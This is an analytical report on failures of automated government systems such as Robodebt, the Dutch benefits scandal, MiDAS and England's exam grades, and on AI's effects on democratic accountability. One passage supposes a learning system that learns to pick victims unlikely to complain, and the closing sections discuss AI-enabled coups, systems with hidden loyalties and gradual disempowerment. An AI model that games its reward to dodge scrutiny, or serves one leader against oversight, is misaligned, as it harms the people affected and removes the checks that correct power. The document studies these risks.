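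An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to 381,000 of them and cancel what the others still owed. Compensation took longer. The court approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the victims had not had, their lawyers appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia expects the simpler payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the individually assessed ones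 to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had promised.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax administration has paid parents an allowance toward childcare. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected other Dutch benefits through fake addresses, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The benefits department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the same sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, states that managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. A benefit mistakenly withdrawn from an honest parent could count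 toward the target as much as one withdrawn from a criminal.

Software trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications helped choose whom to check. It scored new applications on several dozen indicators and passed the suspicious ones to staff. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it was discriminatory.

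Most of the financial damage came afterwards, when staff demanded back the whole year's allowance over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Suppose a parent received €9,000 toward childcare costing €10,000 but paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would let her keep 90 percent of the €9,800 actually paid, or €8,820, and return €180. The department would demand all €9,000. The poorest parents received the largest allowances and so owed the most. If officials also judged that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, which could mean reporting late that childcare had stopped, she had to repay everything within 24 months.

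The law did not require this "all or nothing" rule. In 2009 a government legal adviser had recommended judging each case on its merits, but officials chose the strict reading because they thought they were dealing with fraudsters. They also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, assuming without any supporting figures that 80 percent were in the wrong. The Dutch case is therefore mainly evidence of how a democracy corrects a bureaucracy that applies rules mechanically, and only partly of how it corrects software.

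The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the strict rule for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an official in the department, wrote a memo arguing that the department had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the memo did not reach the responsible minister. In August the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the treatment of the same group, 232 families. A month later the minister told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. The Council of State reversed itself in October 2019, and the government replaced the rule that December.

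The whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the child benefits scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more widely and warned that something similar could happen again (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

Redress has been slow and expensive. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) gives the government's figures to the end of 2025. By then the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims, a third of whom it had initially turned down. They received an average of about €40,400 after a full review. Judges had set the redress agency a deadline in 17,937 cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. Redress had cost about €6.9 billion in total, and the government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of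 2027. By February 2026, Sandra Palmen had become the state secretary in charge of redress (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to catch fraud and lower its costs. The agency cut about 400 staff around the same time. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS could wrongly spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. It then sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of deliberate fraud. State law added a penalty of four times the disputed sum, so a person who had drawn $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency seized tax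 refunds and garnished wages.

The state later reviewed the findings. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85 percent of those decisions were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so the difference in error rates does not show exactly how much their involvement helped, but it still left thousands of false findings.

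Lawyers for the claimants, including a law clinic at the University of Michigan, noticed the pattern, and the Detroit weekly *Metro Times* publicized it. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. It refunded about $21 million in 2017. The agency fought a separate claim for damages until July 2022, when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million three months later, nine years after the system's launch.

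### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national distribution of grades similar to earlier years'. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the proposed grades to be generous, so its model did not use them for larger classes. The model used a school's recent results and its current students' earlier attainment to predict how many of each grade the school should get, then gave out the grades in rank order.

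If the model predicted two top grades for a class of 20, the third-ranked student could not get one, however good she was. The model therefore held back the best students at schools with poor past results. For classes of five or fewer the model used the teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they taught more small classes.

The system came close to its target. In 2019 about 25 percent of A-level grades, which decide university places, were A or A*. The model raised this to about 28 percent, while teachers would have raised it to 38 percent. But when students received their results on 13 August 2020, almost 40 percent of the grades, around 280,000, were lower than their teachers had proposed.

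Students protested outside the education department, lawyers prepared challenges, and Conservative MPs complained to their own government. On 17 August ministers let every student have whichever grade was higher. Universities then had to find room for students they had already rejected, and some students had to wait a year. The correction was fast partly because nobody insisted on finding the right grades, and it brought back the grade inflation that the model had been designed to prevent.

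### Days or years

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | England's exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number pursued | A$1.7 billion in savings | €25 million a year in withdrawn benefits | More fraud caught at lower cost | A grade distribution like earlier years' |
| Error | Spread a year's pay evenly over fortnights | Reclaimed a year's allowance for a small mistake, with citizenship in the risk score | Spread a quarter's pay evenly over weeks and took silence for fraud | Applied a school's past results to individual students |
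| Scale of harm | About 433,000 people | 43,753 recognized parents | About 44,000 false findings | About 280,000 lowered grades |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, welfare groups, reporters | Parents' lawyer, ombudsman, reporters, two MPs | Claimants' lawyers, a local newspaper | Students and schools |
| Time until it stopped | Just over 3 years from full launch | About 10 years | Under 2 years | 4 days |
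| Redress | Refunds from 2020, payments still going out in 2028 | Payments due to finish in 2027 | Refunds in 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 | Higher grades at once |

The exam grades had most of the features that make a harm easy to correct. They were sudden, visible and plainly the government's doing. Hundreds of thousands of families received them on the same morning, and many could compare them with a teacher's opinion. Welfare recipients received letters one at a time, with no explanation of the sum, and many assumed they had made a mistake.

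Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Robodebt was front-page news in January 2017 and continued for almost three more years. Ministers had also spent years telling voters that welfare fraud was common, though the Royal Commission heard that it was minuscule. It was much harder to portray eighteen-year-olds who had missed a university place as cheats. Stopping Robodebt also meant giving up savings already in the budget, whereas the teachers' grades were on file and cost the Treasury almost nothing to restore. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, but I expect the budget and the low standing of the victims to explain most of the delay.

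Elections explain little of the difference in speed. Boris Johnson's government had a large majority and did not have to face voters until 2024, yet it gave way in four days. Australians re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt in May 2019, after more than two years of bad publicity. Michigan re-elected its governor in 2014, while MiDAS was running and few people had heard of it. Mark Rutte's party won the Dutch election of March 2021, two months after his cabinet had resigned over the scandal.

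### Courts, reporters, legislators and whistleblowers

Judges had the most direct effect in the welfare cases, because officials have little room to dispute a ruling that a debt is unlawful. But judges can rule only on the cases that reach them, and an agency can avoid a ruling by quietly settling with anyone who is likely to win, as Australia's did for two years. The Dutch courts contributed to the delay by approving the rule for most of a decade, which gave officials a reason not to change it. The Council of State later admitted that it should have changed course earlier.

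Reporters made each problem public, but publicity ended it quickly only in England. Legislators were effective when they persisted. Omtzigt and Leijten extracted facts that the Dutch tax administration had withheld, and in November 2019 parliament forced the government to suspend compulsory collection. An Australian Senate committee criticized Robodebt in 2017, but the government ignored it. In England, a parliamentary committee warned about the grading model a month before the results, also without effect.

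Insiders such as Palmen saw the problems early but could not stop them. In Australia, a welfare officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain that the scheme was raising false debts. Such warnings mattered mainly later, when inquiries could demand the documents. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. It existed only because the Labor party promised it and won the May 2022 election. Elections in Australia helped to establish the truth and pay the victims, but did not help to stop the harm.

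Few of the people responsible were punished. When Justice Jonathan Beach approved the 2026 settlement, he criticized officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. NACC cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that one of the four was Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. NACC found the other two corrupt but did not refer them for prosecution. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Felicity de Somerville. The agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. An official who expected this outcome in 2017 would have had little personal reason to speak up.

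### AI tools and government cuts

Since 2025, some officials have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide what to cut. The best-documented examples come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Donald Trump set up in January 2025.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, a DOGE engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them without harming patient care. The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The program misread about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth about $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 as munchable, and ProPublica found that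 the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said its staff had reviewed every contract before cancelling it. Lavingia agreed that his program made mistakes and said nobody should simply follow its output. Democratic senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds history, literature and museums, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. Documents and testimony from the lawsuits later showed that DOGE staff had pasted short summaries of grants into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a grant to replace a museum's heating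 and cooling system.

In July 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to Authors Guild members, ruling that the government had probably punished them for their views. Her decision came about three months after the cancellations, much faster than the courts had acted on Robodebt. But it depended on the government's motive, so the same challenge might have failed against a tool that cancelled grants at random. The grant holders also had national organizations and experienced lawyers, which most people on unemployment benefits do not have.

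Both tools only made recommendations, and a person formally approved each cut. Human approval should catch errors, but it also lets an agency deny that the software decided anything. The public learned how the tools worked only because someone gave ProPublica the code and the lawsuits forced the government to hand over its records.

### How far the comparison goes

The older systems were unusually easy to understand. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that Robodebt was wrong, and a judge could explain why in a sentence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts can check them. Publication would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging immediately, but it would help less with a model whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Even the simpler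 Dutch risk model drew no official criticism until 2020, after the government had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule.

Each system also did a single job, and the government could switch it off without disrupting much else. The teachers' grades were ready, and Australia could go back to checking files by hand. Michigan was in a weaker position because it had already cut many of the staff who used to do the work. A government that had used AI for years throughout its welfare offices might have nobody left who could take over. These governments also owned their systems or could order changes to them, whereas officials may have less control over a model that belongs to an AI company.

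The four systems are also a biased sample, because each became a scandal. Automated decisions that harm people without their noticing would not appear in the table above, so the average correction is probably slower than these cases suggest.

Officials hid the problems with these systems, but the software only kept applying the same rule and did nothing to avoid correction. Even so, Robodebt did most of its damage to people who failed to reply, because their silence triggered the averaging. A learning system rewarded for every debt recovered could discover that pattern and start choosing people who were unlikely to complain. Its errors would then lead to fewer of the appeals, news stories and lawsuits that eventually ended Robodebt.

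## Could better data and AI replace elections and a free press?

Robodebt ended only after people had complained, talked to reporters and sued. A government that could track every harvest, household budget and illness as they changed might notice and correct its mistakes before anyone protested. Economists have argued about a version of this idea since the 1920s, when socialists hoped to replace markets with central plans.

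### Hayek and local knowledge

Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, economists of the Austrian school, argued that central economic planning was bound to fail. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could imitate a market by raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. He thought the board could improve on a market by accounting for harms that prices leave out. In the 1960s Lange added that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second.

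In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that a planner would find the calculation easier than gathering the facts it requires, because nobody ever has them all. Each person knows a few, such as that a particular machine is idle or that a ship is about to leave half empty. Prices let people act on what others know without anyone having to collect it. When a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

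Computers can now collect many local facts of the kind Hayek described, such as how full a company's ships are. But Hayek also called competition a discovery procedure, because people learn some things only by acting. A manufacturer may not know how little tin he could manage with until tin becomes expensive, so no database can contain that figure in advance.

The economist J. Bradford DeLong thinks Scott repeats Hayek's case against planning without saying so. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, found six references to Hayek in Scott's index but none to *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, and none to von Mises. He calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, so he is not defending Hayek's politics. He suspects that Scott kept his distance for fear of looking like a libertarian.

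Scott had already written in his introduction that he was making no case for "politically unfettered market coordination", because markets standardize things too, though capitalists simplify only when it is profitable. DeLong considers this comparison of markets with states "at best undemonstrated". He points out that supermarket tomatoes bred for machine picking have little taste, but people buy them because they are cheap. A company that ignores its workers' skills also tends to lose business to one that uses them.

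DeLong is right about the debt to Hayek, and right that a customer who can leave gives a company both information and a reason to act on it. But this protects only customers. A steelmaker learns nothing from the price of steel about neighbours who breathe its smoke but buy no steel. Markets therefore solve part of the knowledge problem, but people still need courts, newspapers and votes.

### Can language models record what statistics lose?

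Until recently, a central office that wanted to know about millions of people had to turn them into numbers or categories. Language models can now read letters, interviews and complaints in people's own words. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that this could let large institutions see context. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records only what happened, and thick description, which also explains what it meant to the people involved. A hospital's readmission rate is a thin description. Patients' accounts of whether they can work and look after their families again are much thicker, but they were too expensive to use on a large scale when only people could read them.

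Kommers and colleagues do not test their proposal, and they list unsolved problems, such as how to keep conflicting interpretations instead of merging them into one.

Some practical knowledge would be fairly easy to record this way. Prussian villagers could have told an interviewer that they fed leaves to cattle and made medicine from bark, and a language model could have sorted thousands of such interviews. But nobody could have told the interviewer that the second crop of spruce would grow badly, because nobody had grown one. Other knowledge is hard to put into words. DeLong mentions the flick of the wrist that makes a supermarket scanner read a bar code, and a lecturer's sense that the audience has stopped following.

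People also hide information from the state. In China in 1959, a hidden reserve of grain could keep a family alive. A state with good enough data to find every reserve would have starved more villagers.

Even when a model reads a detailed account, an official may ask it for a very brief answer. DOGE staff had ChatGPT reduce each grant to fewer than 120 characters about diversity, which left out nearly everything the scholars had written.

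### Knowing about a harm and acting on it

Better data can improve the information effect of democratic feedback, but the incentive effect depends on what happens to rulers if they don't act.

Suppose a government learns of 50 percent of harms and corrects 10 percent of those. It then corrects 5 percent of all harms. Perfect information would raise this only to 10 percent. If the government still learned of only 50 percent of harms but corrected 80 percent of those, it would correct 40 percent of all harms.

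New data helps most when a government already wants to act. Several of the disasters in earlier sections continued after the people in charge knew enough to stop them. Stalin closed Ukraine's borders to starving peasants in 1933 because he knew they were trying to leave. Australian officials kept averaging incomes for more than a year after they had legal advice that it was probably unlawful. In Malawi, by contrast, ministers had a reason to prevent a famine, and better estimates of the cassava crop might have saved lives.

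It also matters who receives the information. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that autocrats want to know public opinion without letting the public know it, so some run opinion polls that only officials may read. A newspaper report on hunger informs both the ruler and his critics, while a private AI summary of the same facts informs only the ruler.

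A well-meaning autocrat might still make good use of such a summary. Nyerere wanted Tanzania's villages to succeed, and he might have changed course if he had seen early on how far people had to walk to their fields. But autocrats' officials often corrupt the data.

### How autocracies distort their own statistics

The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked their findings. Most governments would not do this, but nearly all would like to report faster economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that governments reported with satellite images of lights at night. These lights generally get brighter as an economy grows, and a statistics office cannot alter them.

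Martinez compared night-time light with reported gross domestic product (GDP) in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52 percent over 21 years would be reported as having grown by 75 percent.

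The gap remained after Martinez allowed for countries' economic structure and level of development. Differences in these, such as a different mix of industries, could make lights track output differently in autocracies even if governments reported honestly. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. Magee and Doces's *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* also used night lights and estimated that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

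These studies do not show that rulers believe their own figures. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. A false growth rate may be meant for the public and foreign lenders. The false harvest reports of 1958 were more dangerous because they came from lower officials and the government used them to decide how much grain to collect.

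Automatic monitoring can sometimes prevent officials from distorting data. China's cities used to report their own air pollution, but the central government gradually replaced their reports with monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35 percent immediately after automatic monitoring began. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the cities had been hiding much of their pollution.

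This is good evidence that an autocracy can get more honest data without elections. But smog was an unusually easy problem for Beijing to care about, because the public was angry about it and the country's leaders breathed the same air.

Publicity may also discourage Chinese officials from lying. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) reports that Chinese cities exaggerated their GDP less where social media articles gave specific economic data. There was no similar link for articles without such data. This is only a correlation, and officials with nothing to hide may publish more data.

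### Spirals of delusion

Distorted data could do more damage once a government trains AI on it. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may worsen an autocrat's errors because it learns from feedback. A machine-learning system makes a guess, scores it against a chosen objective, and adjusts. In a democracy, votes, protests and news reports supply feedback from outside the system. An autocrat's beliefs influence the objective, the data and how officials read the results, so the system's output tends to confirm those beliefs.

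They give the example of software that uses arrest records to decide where to send the police. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have always sent 60 percent of their patrols to one of them. That district will produce about 60 percent of the arrests. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will send 60 percent there again next year, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the decision. Residents of a democracy can protest and have some chance of changing how patrols are assigned, but where protest is dangerous, officials may never learn that anything is wrong.

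Farrell and colleagues also describe how local officials in China have undermined systems meant to inform the central government. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China set up an online network for reporting diseases. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, the city's authorities punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and they kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings were over. In the campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to improve the figures. China's leader, Xi Jinping, later questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

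These cases show that officials can defeat a reporting system, but neither involved an AI system misleading anyone. Farrell later admitted that the essay's arguments were "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his finding that such AI became less accurate as past censorship increased. People who expect punishment stop writing what they think, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.

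Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, improved it significantly. Yang and Margaret Roberts therefore warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can help autocrats repress people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is less worried, because political talk on foreign platforms differs from the coded language people use inside China, and studies find that foreign posts do not fully make up for the biased data at home. The two views are compatible if foreign posts make up for only part of that bias.

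Yang measured how well AI finds posts to censor, which is a different task from telling a ruler which policies are failing. But both tasks depend on people writing honestly, so the problem probably affects both.

The people around a ruler also influence how he interprets the data. In the model from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. An accurate AI report would help such a ruler only if somebody dared to show it to him and he trusted it over his advisers.

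### What complaints tell an autocrat

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would favour dictatorships. In his view, concentrating information handicapped them in the twentieth century but could become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first. Even without AI, autocrats can learn what people want by reading petitions, running complaint websites and leaving some criticism online. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that Chinese censors often left harsh attacks on leaders alone but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets.

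Complaint systems let citizens pressure officials as well as inform them. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to organize a protest or report them to higher officials. Writers who described themselves as loyal party members got no more replies than anyone else.

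The experiment supports both sides. Many officials answered people who could not vote them out, which the usual contrast between authoritarian rule and democracy would not predict. But although every county had received a request for help, the threats changed how many replied. Officials' incentive to reply came from fear of unrest or of a superior, and the censors were working to reduce the fear of unrest.

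People with little power to cause trouble can expect less from such a system. Distelhorst and Hou (2014), in *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior*, found that Chinese local officials were 33 percent less likely to help people with Muslim names than people without such names who made the same request. Officials in democracies discriminate too, but their victims can at least publish the evidence and campaign against those officials.

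A reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 using reports from local officials and informants, so it may not need better data. That may be true if its aim is to stay in power. But the party also stayed in power through the Great Leap famine, so a government can survive without knowing or caring enough to protect its people.

### AI as a way to consult the public

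When voters choose between two parties every four years, the government learns almost nothing about which policies each voter objects to. Opinion polls add detail, but respondents choose from fixed answers to questions somebody else has written. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a representative group first learns about an issue and discusses it, but its members still choose from fixed options. Language models may allow many people to answer in their own words.

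In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

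More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers got similar results with a smaller group chosen to resemble the British population.

These effects are real but fairly small. A human mediator's statement still won 44 percent of the time. The participants were also discussing policies that nobody was about to carry out, so they gave up nothing by agreeing. People may be less accommodating when the question is whose house a new road will replace. The system also does not check whether an opinion rests on false information.

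### Should an AI summary ever replace a vote?

If AI can describe in detail what people want, a government might be tempted to act on that description instead of holding an election. Isaac Asimov imagined this in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single American and works out how everyone else would have voted. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* to warn against making AI summaries binding. They want people to treat a summary as a compass that suggests possible directions but never settles which one to take.

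Their main reason is that a public has no single, definite will for a machine to measure. What people say they want depends on the options offered, the wording of the question and whom they have talked to. Hayek made a similar point about prices, which do not exist until people have to choose. Every method of combining opinions also reflects a choice by its designer.

Suppose 60 townspeople and 40 farmers are considering a dam that would flood some of the farms. One proposal is to build it now, which 54 townspeople and 4 farmers support, 58 people in all. Another is to build it only after every displaced farmer has received new land, which 30 townspeople and 24 farmers support, 54 in all. The first proposal wins if supporters are simply counted. The second would do better in some online consultation tools, which look for statements that otherwise dissimilar people support. Either method is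 reasonable, but whoever chooses between them may also be deciding which proposal wins.

Revel and Pénigaud do see a use for such tools. Before people vote, a summary could show them that they agree more than they thought, or explain why they disagree. It could also include people who cannot vote, such as children, prisoners and foreign residents, about whom politicians learn especially little from elections.

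Even a perfect AI summary of public opinion could not remove anyone from office. In 1977, Indian voters told Indira Gandhi what they thought of the sterilization drive by voting her government out. If she had only consulted them through AI, she would have learned their views and decided for herself how to respond.

### A government that outsiders can understand

AI might also help citizens and courts understand the government. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) calls this scrutability and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, since it makes officials understandable to society.

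In Caputo's account, the United States has struggled since the 1880s with what he calls a capability-accountability trap. Government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but voters, legislators and judges can't follow what the experts are doing. Courts responded by checking whether agencies had followed the right procedures, and over time the procedures themselves became an obstacle. A recent change to the limit on fine soot in the air took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency's explanation ran to 200 pages.

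American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes three legal changes to keep such systems under control.

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, how they tested and monitored it, and which version they used.
- An agency that updated a model enough to change the rule it applies would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.
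- Courts would give weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise.

He also hopes that courts, legislators and the public will use AI to search an agency's records and test its reasoning. A tenants' association that cannot afford to hire a lawyer for a month might be able to use it to examine a 200-page document in an afternoon.

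The dossier would help catch errors like Robodebt's, since a test on a few hundred past cases would have shown that averaging produced false debts. It would be weaker against dishonesty. Officials who misled the Ombudsman could also have written a misleading dossier, and an agency that knows the audit standards can design a system to pass them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Judges who trusted the audit might then approve a harmful system for years, much as the Dutch courts did with the all-or-nothing rule.

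Caputo says politicians might not adopt his plan, and agencies might not carry it out well. The plan also depends on people outside the agency being able to get its records. A language model could have searched the Robodebt documents far faster than the Royal Commission's staff did, but nobody outside the government could have given it those documents until a change of government brought an inquiry.

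## Is AI weakening the means by which citizens correct those in power?

Besides voting and suing, citizens have checked those in power by refusing to work, pay or fight, by protesting in the streets, and by learning from newspapers what their rulers had done. Several researchers argue that AI could weaken each of these checks. Some of the effects they describe have already happened, and the rest are forecasts.

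### Rulers who need fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that elections only partly explain why governments serve their people tolerably well. A state also needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a state without it.

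AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, the companies running them would pay most of the taxes, and a government would lose little revenue when its citizens were ill, badly schooled or on strike. If AI ran surveillance and weapons, the government would need fewer police officers and soldiers. If AI drafted laws and decided cases, there would be fewer clerks and judges to bend rules that made no sense. Governments would have ordinary reasons for each change, such as saving money or keeping up with rival states. All of this could happen while elections continued and without any ruler planning it.

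The closest historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues say such states become less responsive to their citizens, but the evidence is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to protect dictators in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry's profits from foreign companies. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, it should be more dangerous in dictatorships and weak democracies than in old, stable democracies.

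*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. But voters who saw their influence shrinking could tax AI companies, restrict the technology or pay everyone an income from it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such measures. Their argument remains a forecast, and by their own figures about 60 percent of American national income still goes to labour, as it has for over a century.

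Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about a faster change. Seizing power illegally has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or warn others. AI could do the work of many of these people. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 3 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that somebody exposes it is 95 percent. If AI replaces all but 10 of them, that chance falls to 26 percent. Davidson and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

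People's refusal to cooperate recently protected democracy in South Korea. On 3 December 2024 the elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff and protesters blocked their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Soldiers can stall, much as Polish farmers did on their collectives, but an autonomous drone would stall only if somebody had designed it to.

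Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and giving several institutions access to the same systems, so that no leader has a monopoly. Every copy of a trained system would refuse the same order, which is an advantage over relying on each person's conscience. But whoever controlled the training could also remove the refusal from every copy, whereas a general has to persuade soldiers separately. No government has yet replaced enough soldiers or officials with AI to show whether such safeguards work.

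### Surveillance and protest

There is better evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government prevent protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China, where local police buy software that identifies people in camera footage. It linked reports of local unrest to government purchasing records. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts.

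Police forces bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest in their area. Because police buy more where they expect trouble, comparing places that have a lot of it with places that have little would not show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is beyond officials' control. Weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect on unrest where police had already bought more of the software. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the reduction probably came from policing rather than from some other feature of places that buy a lot of technology.

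The same police forces later hired fewer staff and moved toward skilled desk jobs. This is a small, observed example of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, though China still employs a great many police officers.

The companies also gained. Within two years of winning a contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and was three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

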